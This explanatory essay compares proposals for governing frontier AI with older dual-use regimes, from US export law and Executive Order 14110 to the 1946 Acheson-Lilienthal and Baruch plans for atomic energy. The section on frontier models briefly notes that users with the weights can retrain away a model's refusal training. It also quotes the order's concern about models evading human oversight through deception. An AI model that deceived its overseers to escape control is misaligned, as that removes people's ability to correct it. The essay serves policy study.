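# Institutions and Law for Very Powerful Technologies: AI Proposals Compared with Dual-Use Governance

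## Dual-use technology and what an oversight institution can do

Dual-use technologies are technologies, materials and knowledge that can be used for both peaceful and seriously harmful ends. Nuclear fission is used in power stations and in bombs, and the methods that help a laboratory make a vaccine can help someone else make a pathogen. Since 1945 governments have created inspectorates, treaties, export licences and safety regulators to prevent the harm while keeping the benefits. In 2023 the US government began to treat the most capable artificial intelligence as dual-use too. Much of the debate over AI law since then has been about which of the older arrangements suit it.

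### What counts as dual use

The term "dual-use" comes from arms control. *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation* (Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens, 2026) traces it to a 1993 text on weapons of mass destruction, whose writers evidently assumed the idea was already familiar. Export law still uses the term in roughly that sense. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines a dual-use item as one that has civil applications as well as terrorist, military or mass-destruction ones (*"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*). The European Union's definition covers anything with both civil and military uses, expressly including software and technology (EUR-Lex, *Dual use export controls*). Life scientists often use the term more widely, for research that could seriously damage public health if misused, whether or not an army is involved. This wider sense suits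 AI better, since the feared user may be a criminal or a lone attacker.

Calling AI dual-use describes a problem but does not determine what rule should follow. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens separate the term's descriptive sense (the thing has two kinds of use) from its regulatory sense (the thing is on a control list) and from a moral sense in which civilian use is good and military use bad. They reject the moral sense, and one of their counterexamples is a quantum brain scanner designed to assess blast injuries in service personnel.

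What a rule can do depends heavily on the form the technology takes. Plutonium is a dual-use material because, once a plant has separated it from spent reactor fuel, it can go into new fuel or into a bomb. An inspector can weigh it and notice when some is missing. A uranium enrichment plant is dual-use equipment because the same plant can supply a power station or a weapons programme, so the inspector has to find out how the owner runs the machines.

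Knowledge is harder to oversee. Published genome sequences of pathogens support diagnosis and vaccine development, as *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* points out, but open access to them also helps anyone who wants to synthesise the organism. *Consent and its discontents* treats the cheap synthesis of viral genomes as the standard case of the "dual-use dilemma", in which it is unclear how to prevent the misuse without giving up the benefit.

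A general-purpose system can do many jobs with little or no rebuilding. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) gives the example of a language model that answers customers' questions and could, with some adaptation, analyse intelligence for an army. Even a specialised model can be put to a different use. According to *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a model that designs therapeutic antibodies against influenza could also help someone make a virus bind more tightly to human cells.

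Hickey uses two measures from arms-control research to show why this matters for oversight. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell civilian from military use, and integration is how widely the technology is used across the economy and the armed forces. Low distinguishability forces inspectors to look closely, and high integration means that a close inspection may expose other secrets. Outsiders can't easily tell what an enrichment plant is being used for, but the plant is separate from the rest of a country's industry, so a government can open it to inspectors without exposing much else. Foundation models (large models, trained on broad data, that serve as the basis for many applications) tend to have low distinguishability and high integration. Hickey thinks this varies with the stage of development, however, and regards computing power as the most promising input for separating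 civilian from military use.

### Frontier models, training compute and weights

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Today's frontier models will soon lose that status as more capable ones are released.

Such a model is a network of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight, and these model weights make up the trained model. During training, the developer runs the network through billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). This first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In a second stage, called post-training, developers refine the model and usually teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Building a leading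 system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Regulators are interested in it because it leaves physical traces, such as chips, buildings and electricity bills. According to figures Hickey cites, the training compute of frontier models doubled about every ten months between 2015 and 2022.

An AI model's weights are a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model without repeating the training. A developer that keeps the file private and sells access over the internet can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or repair a fault for everyone at once. A developer that publishes the file gives up these controls. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the model can still use it and pass it on. A user with the weights can also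 undo the model's refusal training by retraining it on harmful examples. Bengio and colleagues report that removing dangerous material from the training data beforehand resists this kind of tampering about ten times better than defences added later, though it may cause the model to lose some useful abilities.

The biggest physical difference between AI models and nuclear material is that models can be copied. A state that surrenders its plutonium no longer has it, but when a company withdraws a published model, others can keep the copies they have downloaded. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks of released weights as spreading "internationally and irreversibly".

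Secrecy gives only partial protection. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers. Developers can also acquire some of a stronger model's ability without its weights by training a smaller model on its answers, a method called distillation. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the best closed models less than a year ahead of open-weight models on prominent benchmarks.

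### The "dual-use foundation model" in US law

AI models entered the vocabulary of dual-use control on October 30, 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The Federal Register's text of *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines a "dual-use foundation model" by a string of conditions. The model is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (it learns by predicting parts of the data, without human labels). It has at least tens of billions of parameters, and it applies across a wide range of contexts. Finally, it performs at a high level, or someone could easily modify it to do so, on tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order gives three examples:

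- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- evading human control or oversight through deception.

A model with built-in safeguards still met the definition, which makes sense because users can easily remove the safeguards. The third example, a model that escapes oversight, stretches the older concept of dual use. Such a model could be dangerous even if no user meant harm, whereas plutonium is dangerous because of what a person might do with it.

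The order used an existing statute, the Defense Production Act, to require companies to report information to the government, but it did not require anyone to get permission to train or release a model. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

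A definition built on danger is awkward to apply before the model exists, so the order set interim thresholds in arithmetic. The reporting duties covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. For a cluster the figure was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, together with fast internal networking. The numbers fit together: a cluster exactly at the limit, running flat out, would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under twelve days. (Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so in practice it would take longer.)

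The number of operations used to train a model is a proxy for how dangerous it is, and a fixed threshold becomes less reliable over time. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the amount of computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. On that trend, a model trained in 2025 could be as capable as one just over the threshold in 2023 and still fall well below it. Legislators, including those in the European Union, have still used compute thresholds because a company can estimate the number before training begins.

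The order lasted less than fifteen months. Executive Order 14148 revoked it on January 20, 2025, as the White House reported to Congress in *House Document 119-28* (2025).

### What an institution can do

An oversight body is an organisation with authority to set rules for a technology, inspect those who hold it, or stop them. People who call for "an IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) for AI" often have different powers in mind, so it helps to consider each function separately.

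- Own the technology. The institution holds the dangerous materials or facilities itself and nobody else may, as in the early postwar plans that Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes, under which nations would have surrendered dangerous nuclear work to an international organisation.
- License it. An activity is forbidden until the authority approves it, which puts the burden of making the case on the applicant.
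- Inspect it. Officials visit sites, check records and measure materials to find out whether the holder is keeping the rules.
- Set standards. The institution writes down what safe practice looks like, and may leave it to others to require it.
- Control exports. A government demands permission before listed goods, software or knowledge go abroad; in the EU an exporter has to name the destination, the end-user and the intended use.
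- Investigate incidents. After an accident or a suspected violation, investigators establish what happened, as the fact-finding missions of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) do.
- Assign liability. A statute or a court decides who pays for harm, and under strict liability the defendant pays even without having been careless.

Ho and colleagues list eight functions, adding some gentler ones such as supporting safety research, building scientific consensus and widening access to the technology. Offering access can also encourage states to join. The IAEA and the OPCW both help members with peaceful uses, and *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) interprets this help as part of what persuades states to take part.

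Many institutions can find a violation but have no power to stop it. The IAEA can inspect, and its board can refer a state to the UN Security Council, but any sanctions come from the Council.

### What kind of rule stands behind it

A binding treaty creates legal duties between the states that join. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties "hard law" because they combine legal obligations with an institution and a verification system. Not all treaties have all three; the Biological Weapons Convention binds its members but has no formal procedure for inspecting them. A treaty can also stop working while still formally in force. Russia halted inspections under New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023.

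A national statute binds people and companies directly, and courts enforce it. Treaties bind governments, so they usually apply to private laboratories only through national statutes. An executive order is weaker than a statute because it relies on powers that a statute has already given the president, and the next president can revoke it by signing another order.

Voluntary commitments bind only those who make them, and only for as long as they choose. In 2025 twelve AI companies published or updated documents on how they would manage the risks of more capable models, and Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management in the field was still voluntary. Under the current US order on frontier models, from June 2026, companies are asked but not required to submit to review before release. The Congressional Research Service warns in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026)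 of gaps if major developers decline.

A professional norm is looser still. It is an expectation shared among practitioners, and the main penalty for breaking it is damage to reputation. Practitioners can start a norm without any government. For instance, quantum physicists in the group Disarm Quantum are gathering signatures for a manifesto that rejects military use of their research. It is unclear whether such a norm can hold against defence funding.

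### Five questions for every case

Wasil and colleagues compared five international agreements by purpose, core powers, governance and non-compliance. Those headings work well for treaties but leave out timing, which matters a great deal for a technology whose copies nobody can recall. Five slightly different questions make it possible to compare a treaty with an export rule or a liability statute.

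1. What does the institution control? It may be a material, a machine, a piece of knowledge, a finished system or only a particular use. For AI the candidates include chips, training runs and weights.
2. At what point does the control apply? A rule can take effect before anyone builds the technology, before release or export, during use, or after harm. Once a developer has published a model's weights, a rule can still punish misuse, but it can no longer contain the model.
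3. Who exercises it? The answer includes how the body reaches decisions. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which states coordinate export controls, works by consensus, and critics accuse Russia of using this to block updates to its lists.
4. What power does it have to stop an activity? Some bodies can refuse a licence or close a site, while others can only report what they have found.
5. Did the institution exist before people used the technology? The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997, some eighty years after armies first used mustard gas, and its inspectors had old stockpiles to see destroyed as well as factories to watch.

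## Should institutions come before use?

Governments tend to write rules for a technology after a war or an accident has shown what it can do. Many people who have thought about very powerful technologies want the rules to come first. Some scientists who worked on the atomic bomb asked in 1945 for an international agreement before anyone used it, and the biologists who met at Asilomar in California in 1975 drew up safety rules for genetic engineering while the field was still young.

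The argument for acting first goes roughly like this:

1. Some technologies can do harm that nobody can undo.
2. People who already hold a powerful technology come to profit from it or depend on it, and they resist control.
3. Rules are therefore cheapest before those interests form.
4. So an oversight body should exist before anyone uses the technology.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because it also depends on whether a body created so early can know enough to be useful. Much of the disagreement is about this question.

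### Harm that nobody can undo

In *Technology and Responsibility*, the philosopher Hans Jonas (1972) argued that modern technology had outgrown inherited ethics. Older moral rules dealt with neighbours and contemporaries, and nobody was blamed for the remote effects of a well-meant act. Nobody worried about permanently damaging nature either, because humans seemed too weak to do it. Jonas quotes a chorus by Sophocles in which men plough the Earth year after year without exhausting it.

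Jonas thought technology changed this because its effects now spread across the planet, add up over time and can't be reversed. Each generation also acts in a world that its predecessors have altered, so experience is a poor guide. People therefore have a duty to find out what their technology will do. They can't fully meet it because their ability to predict lags behind their ability to build, so Jonas concluded that ignorance of the ultimate effects is itself a reason for restraint.

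Jonas proposed a new moral imperative, to act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". Immanuel Kant had told individuals to ask whether they could will their principle as a universal law without contradicting themselves. Jonas pointed out that people can enjoy the present at the future's expense without contradiction, so Kant's test can't rule it out. He addressed his own imperative to public policy because private conduct doesn't have effects on this scale. But governments answer to people who are alive now, and as Jonas put it, "the non-existent has no lobby". He asked what force could represent the future in the present, and admitted that he had not resolved the prior question of which moral theory could justify doing so.

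In his later book *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Jonas gave bad forecasts priority over good ones. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes the book's central prohibition, that nobody may make humanity as a whole "a stake in the hazards of action". The rule works well against gambling with everyone's survival, but it helps much less with smaller dangers. Somebody also has to decide which forecasts to believe, because anyone with enough imagination can describe how some invention might end the world.

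### Too early to know, too late to act

The claim that rules are easiest to impose early owes much to David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology whose 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* described a "dilemma of control". In a passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he says that people can control a technology in its early stages, but can't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow".

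*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today everyone can see the problems, but change is hard, partly because mature technologies depend on one another and altering one means altering many. There are also political obstacles. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how groups with an interest in a technology's survival gather around it and obstruct later control.

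Half of the dilemma is a reason not to regulate early, though people often cite it as a reason to do so. Collingridge thought that attempts to predict a new technology's social effects were bound to fail. He favoured decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and fix it before it does much damage. He also wanted societies to keep several technical options open. For instance, a system of many small units is easier to change than a few huge plants with specialised infrastructure. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma constantly but engage much less with these remedies.

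Croy identified a problem with them. Being able to correct mistakes costs money, and early on nobody can tell how much of that ability is worth paying for. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. He answers that ignorance comes in degrees. The effects of an electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of a petrol car in 1908. Where people know very little, he recommends pursuing several lines of development and making sure that some are correctable.

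The case for early institutions is stronger because people can often see that a decision is irreversible without knowing what harm will follow. A government doesn't need a forecast to know that a developer can't recall model weights after publishing them. That is enough to justify having someone in a position to ask questions before publication, but not enough to justify a ban.

### The vulnerable world

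The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and a piece of glass. He considers it lucky that real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce.

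Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point give people capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing serious crimes, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

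This could also happen without lone attackers. States might acquire a weapon that gives an advantage to whoever strikes first, or millions of people might each gain a little from an activity whose combined effect is ruinous for everyone. Bostrom concludes that a general defence would need both extremely effective policing and strong global governance.

In the policing system Bostrom describes, everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that upload continuously. AI would flag suspicious behaviour to officers, who could question the wearer or send police or a drone. Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it would take up less than 1% of world output. The global authority would have to be able to overrule any state. If one malicious person could start a pandemic that killed billions, he writes, it would be unacceptable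 for even one country to refuse the necessary surveillance, including on grounds of privacy. Under his hypothesis, a superpower dominant enough to impose such a scheme on everyone else could take the place of the global authority.

Bostrom argues that institutions may need to be built before the danger appears because they take a long time to set up. During the Cold War, both sides accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real threat, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. States need time to argue, negotiate and set up an organisation, and by the time the last holdout joins, another state may have changed its mind. A surveillance system would also take many years to build. But there could be as little as a few days or hours of warning if somebody posted online a simple way to turn a published laboratory result into a weapon. He therefore considers building the system in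 advance and leaving most of it switched off.

Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says almost nothing about the objections to surveillance and world government, and says that he has not judged whether either would be desirable overall. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as requiring background checks in some laboratories and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers.

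Bostrom's own definitions create a problem for the sweeping version. He counts institutional designs as technologies, so an institution could itself be a black ball. A world authority with total surveillance could do irreversible harm, and its officials would have strong reasons to resist losing their powers. Bostrom recognises this danger (he calls such an order a single point of failure) and suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before anyone can use the system. But the first two premises of the argument for early oversight also apply to the overseer, so they favour the narrow measures, which a later government could repeal.

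### The case for building first

Adam Thierer (2016), in *Permissionless Innovation*, wants the opposite default. Thierer worked at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that favours markets. He holds that people should generally be free to try new technologies without asking, and that anyone who wants to restrict an invention beforehand should have to prove the need. If problems develop, courts and existing law can deal with them, and people are good at adapting. (Resilience is the general name for relying on adaptation in this way.)

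One of his reasons is that people who write rules in ignorance lock in their mistakes. In the book's first edition, Thierer (2014) recalls that the US government prohibited commercial use of the internet until 1989. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned students in a 1982 handbook that sending email for profit over ARPAnet, the internet's forerunner, was illegal and antisocial. The officials probably meant well and couldn't imagine what they were preventing. Nobody objected that the ban would block online shops and search engines, because those didn't exist yet. *Law Proofing the Future (2026)* similarly argues that, in current technology law, the instinct to legislate is usually stronger than the justification for it.

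The internet example is a good one, but the mistake was reversible. Officials lifted the ban and commerce took off within a few years, though the delay may have been very expensive. A legislature can also make mistakes easier to correct by giving a rule an expiry date or a fixed date for review.

It can go further and write a rule that applies only when a capability appears. Suppose a law requires developers to test each new AI model for its ability to help a non-expert make a pathogen. A developer would have no further duties unless its model exceeded a set level, in which case it would need a licence before release. The regulator would exist from the start and could learn from the test results, and most developers would never have to wait for its approval. The reporting duties in Executive Order 14110 worked somewhat like this, but used training compute as a proxy for capability.

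Triggers of this kind need a test that measures the right thing, and early on nobody may know how to write one. They also have to take effect before an irreversible step. A test that a developer runs after publishing the weights is only useful as a warning. Triggers reduce the harm from acting with too little knowledge, but they don't supply the missing knowledge, so the regulator needs the power to revise both the test and the threshold.

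Thierer's second reason is that delay harms people. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration ordered the company 23andMe to stop marketing health information with its $99 genetic test. Meanwhile volunteers were using 3-D printers to make hands and arms for children born without them, mostly without asking the agency. If regulators had insisted on approval first, those children would have had to wait, and few people would have noticed. Thierer quotes a congressman, Jim Cooper, who said that the future "has no lobbyists". Jonas said almost exactly the same thing in support of the opposite policy, but he meant future people whom a technology might harm, and Thierer means those it might help. Neither group can vote, so the observation doesn't show which policy a government should favor.

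The difference between a delayed benefit and a lasting catastrophe gives a better answer, and Thierer partly accepts it. He allows precaution where harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, as with government limits on owning uranium and bazookas. The dispute is therefore narrower than his book's title suggests. Jonas and Bostrom would agree with him about irreversible catastrophe but would not require it to be probable and immediate. Bostrom argues that once a danger is immediate, there may be no time to build institutions. Thierer would reply that without some such requirement, a frightening story is enough to stop any invention. Both points are right, and together they suggest requiring little evidence to grant a power to inspect and much more to grant a power to prohibit.

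Thierer's third reason is regulatory capture. He argues that established companies exploit fear of new technologies to protect older ones, and cites the taxi commissions that tried to stop Uber and Lyft. A licensing system for AI could have the same effect if large developers helped to write requirements that small ones couldn't afford to meet. But waiting doesn't avoid capture, because the new industry will have its own established companies by then, while an early regulator can start before any company dominates. Whether the regulator stays independent depends on its funding, staff and openness, and problems with these can arise whether it is created early or late.

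Thierer adds that innovators can move to whichever country has the most welcoming rules. An international body is supposed to prevent that, and governments created one such body before the industry it was meant to regulate existed.

### The seabed: a regulator without an industry

Most of the ocean floor lies beyond any country's jurisdiction. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) calls this part "the Area" and treats its minerals as the common heritage of humankind. The International Seabed Authority, established in 1994, regulates mineral activity there. RIFS's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026) explains that member states are supposed to ensure that mining benefits humankind as a whole, share the proceeds fairly and protect the marine environment. The Authority has 171 member states plus the European Union, and it has never authorised commercial mining.

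On timing, the Authority did what the argument recommends. It has been working on a mining code since 2000 and has finished the rules for exploring three types of deposit, including polymetallic nodules, which are lumps on the seabed that contain metals such as nickel, copper and cobalt. *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group, reports that the Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts. The rules for mining itself are still a draft, and two of the Authority's planned organs, including the Enterprise, are still in development.

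The United States has never joined UNCLOS. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under a US statute, including in international waters. *The plume carries no flag* (Mathlouthi, 2026) reports that the government has since begun to license commercial recovery of nodules in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico. The zone holds the largest known concentration of the International Seabed Authority's exploration contracts.

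Delegates from around 85 countries met in Jamaica in July 2026 and again failed to finish the mining code, so negotiations will continue into 2027. Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* reports that the council also extended a contested exploration contract at its July meeting. More than 40 governments now support a moratorium on mining, and some of them may welcome the delay. Two contractors, NORI and TOML, have brought a case against the Authority in the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes it as the first contentious case brought there and the first in which judges have examined the legal limits of the Authority's discretion.

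This record counts against the idea that rules are easy to agree on before a technology is used. Nobody was mining commercially when the negotiations began, but companies already had money at stake in exploration, some governments wanted the metals, and others wanted no mining at all. People acquire interests in a technology as soon as they expect to profit from it, which can be decades before they use it. By that measure, frontier AI some time ago passed the stage when rules would have been easy to agree on.

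No company mined the Area commercially for three decades. The Authority may still deserve some credit for that, but it is hard to know how much, since the work is also difficult and expensive. Its existence also affects how lawyers judge states that haven't joined. Treaties don't bind those states, but Mathlouthi argues that the duties to prevent pollution and to assess environmental impact beforehand bind the United States as customary international law, which applies to states without their signing anything. On this view, the convention's more specific requirement for seabed mining doesn't bind the United States, but is evidence of what reasonable care in such mining involves. These duties matter in practice partly because mining stirs up plumes of sediment that drift beyond the licensed area.

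*Combating unregulated mining* (Wang, 2026) draws on high-seas fishing for ways to put pressure on outsiders. States have used port controls, market access restrictions and subsidy limits against unregulated fishing, and these affect even vessels whose governments never joined the relevant agreements. Wang proposes a similar category of illegal, unreported and unregulated mining. Such measures work only if the miner needs another country's ports or customers, and a country as large as the United States may need neither.

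### What has to be ready, and when

The seabed case is a reason to consider an institution's powers separately from its detailed rules. Detailed rules benefit from knowledge that comes only with experience, and Collingridge and Thierer give good reasons to keep them few and easy to change at first. But if the harm is irreversible, the power to inspect and pause has to exist before the step that makes it so, such as releasing an organism or publishing a file. An institution that has to finish its rules before it can act may still be negotiating them when another body issues the first licence.

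These arguments don't determine what form the institution should take. Jonas named no institution, and Bostrom's reasoning is compatible with either a world authority or a single dominant power. Collingridge's remedies favour arrangements that people can revise, and a national regulator with a review clause is easier to revise than a treaty that every member must agree to amend. A national regulator can also start sooner, but its licences apply only within its own country. An international regulator can cover more countries only if the states with the technology join it, and the United States never became a full member of the Authority.

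## The 1946 plan for international ownership of atomic energy

On June 1, 1945, a committee advising the US government concluded that the atomic bomb should be used against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The news prompted scientists at the bomb project's Chicago laboratory to form their own committee, led by the physicist James Franck, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). They finished their reply in ten days.

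Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued in *The Franck Report* that how the world first learned of the bomb could decide whether nations would ever agree to control it. They thought every country would want to avoid nuclear war, so they saw mistrust as the only real obstacle to an agreement. If the United States built the bomb in secret and suddenly dropped it on a city, few governments would believe that it wanted to abolish such weapons by treaty. The scientists proposed instead demonstrating the bomb to United Nations representatives in a desert or on a barren island.

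The Franck Report also argued that if an agreement was unlikely, there was even more reason to wait, because the arms race would start "not later than the morning after our first demonstration". It suggested that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima.

It is hard to say whether they were right about the damage to trust. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the negotiations that followed, reports that the bombing led the Soviet Union to speed up its own project. But the bombing also frightened the American public and many officials into taking international control seriously. Hardly anyone in government had worked on international control while the bomb was secret. A demonstration on an island might have caused less mistrust, but also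 less alarm.

### Why inspection would fail

In January 1946 the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission, and the US State Department needed a proposal to take to it. A committee under Dean Acheson, the department's second-in-command, asked five consultants to draft one. They were David Lilienthal, who ran a government power company, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, and executives from a telephone company, a chemical company and General Electric. Their proposal, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

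The consultants first tried to design an inspection system for a world in which every nation promised not to build bombs but went on mining uranium and running reactors. They unanimously gave up. Because the same plants can supply both power stations and bombs, inspectors would have to judge each owner's intentions. The consultants cited an estimate that guarding a single uranium enrichment plant of the type then in use would take 300 inspectors. These inspectors would have to check people as well as instruments, and the consultants expected Americans to resent foreign inspectors as much as anyone else would.

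They also doubted that an inspectorate could find good staff, because policing is dull work and might attract the sort of people who had joined the Prohibition squads. An agency that did no research would soon fall behind, and its inspectors would not know how to look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. But their main objection was political. As long as nations competed in atomic energy, each would suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

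### Ownership as a warning system

The consultants proposed giving an international Atomic Development Authority a monopoly on dangerous activities. They called an activity dangerous if it helped to solve one of the three main problems in making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and turning this into a weapon. Nations and companies could do the rest under licence, with light inspection.

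| Only the authority | Nations and companies, under licence |
|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Using radioactive tracers in medicine and research |
| Enriching uranium | Running small research reactors |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and extracting it | Running power reactors on "denatured" fuel |
| Research on atomic explosives | Most other research |

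Under this arrangement, an inspector would not need to judge anyone's intentions. If only the authority were allowed to mine uranium, a national mine would be a violation whatever its owner planned to do with the ore. Barnard and colleagues called the opening of such a mine a "red light", and the same applied to a national enrichment plant or plutonium reactor. Under a treaty that relied on inspection, the mine would be legal and other countries would have to wait for evidence of misuse.

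The warning also had to come early enough to allow a response. The consultants estimated that a country that diverted the fuel from one licensed power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of bombs. A secret programme would have to start with uranium, the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. Geologists believed that rich uranium deposits were confined to a few kinds of place, and the authority would survey the world for these deposits. If it suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to the International Court and ask for access.

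A country could still seize the authority's plants on its own territory, and the authority would have no army able to stop it. The consultants therefore wanted plants and stockpiles spread among nations in a "strategic balance". If one country seized its share, the others could take over theirs and not be at a disadvantage. The plan was unusual in making the institution's own collapse less dangerous.

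The plan's technical basis was weaker. Denaturing meant mixing the fuel with another isotope of the same element, which was supposed to make it useless for bombs but still usable for power. Nuclear Policy 101's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* says that within weeks of the report's publication, government scientists warned that denaturing would not always prevent someone from making a weapon. A country could build a plant to purify the material in one to three years. Bomb designs that American scientists tested later in the 1940s also overcame some of the problems with impure plutonium.

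Uranium turned out to be less scarce than the consultants thought. According to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), prospectors had found so much by the 1950s that controlling the mines was no longer workable. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, but it was weaker than the body proposed in 1946.

The consultants had expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move, and wanted the authority to keep redrawing it. They admitted that they didn't know how the authority could take back an activity already under national control. This might have been a serious problem once countries had built power stations on the assumption that denatured fuel was safe, because the authority would have had to tell them that it wasn't and ask them to hand over the stations.

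### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Under the consultants' plan, the authority would first take control of raw materials, then production plants, and finally explosives. The United States could have kept its bombs at first, and Acheson's committee left it to the US government to decide when to stop making them. The committee estimated that the information needed for the first talks might save a capable rival up to a year on a five-year bomb programme.

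President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. In his speech to the UN commission on June 14, 1946 (*The Baruch Plan*, 1946), Baruch said it had to choose between "the quick and the dead". He kept the proposed international authority but changed much of the rest of the plan.

- Punishment. The consultants had relied on early warning and left the response to governments. Baruch wanted set penalties for violators, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that these could include atomic attack.
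- The veto. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can block its decisions. Baruch insisted that none of them should be able to block punishment for an atomic violation. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called this "unrealistic".
- The order of steps. A survey of Soviet resources would come at the beginning. The N.Z. Press Association's *Control of Atomic Energy* reported that the United States would stop making bombs, and dispose of those it had, once adequate controls were in place.
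- Private industry. Companies would have a larger part in mining and refining.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946), which reversed the order by putting disarmament first. All countries would renounce atomic weapons, and any that had them (only the United States did) would destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws. One UN committee would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would monitor compliance, and the veto would remain.

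In July Gromyko said that critics had misread this as leaving enforcement to individual nations, and that the Security Council could impose sanctions. He also told the delegates that the United States greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, which could not guarantee peace (N.Z. Press Association, *Atomic Energy Control*). Lilienthal's consultants had also concluded that inspection wasn't enough. They wanted to add international ownership, whereas Gromyko said that only cooperation between nations could guarantee peace.

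### From the vote to the Soviet test

The two positions hardly moved. In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, arrived in New York sounding conciliatory, but then attacked the plan and Baruch personally before the General Assembly. By December the commission was debating a text that Gromyko relayed in a telegram (Wilson Center, 1946). According to the text, a ban on atomic weapons was essential but would work only as part of a treaty with a full system of control. At the end of the month the commission adopted its report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Other governments took the abstentions as a veto, since the report now went to the Security Council.

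The talks continued for almost three more years. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, describes how the Security Council sent the problem back to the commission in March 1947. The commission produced a second report that September and a third in May 1948, in which it admitted deadlock. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the talks stopped in November. Meanwhile, the American stockpile grew from about 13 bombs at the end of 1947 to more than 100 in 1949.

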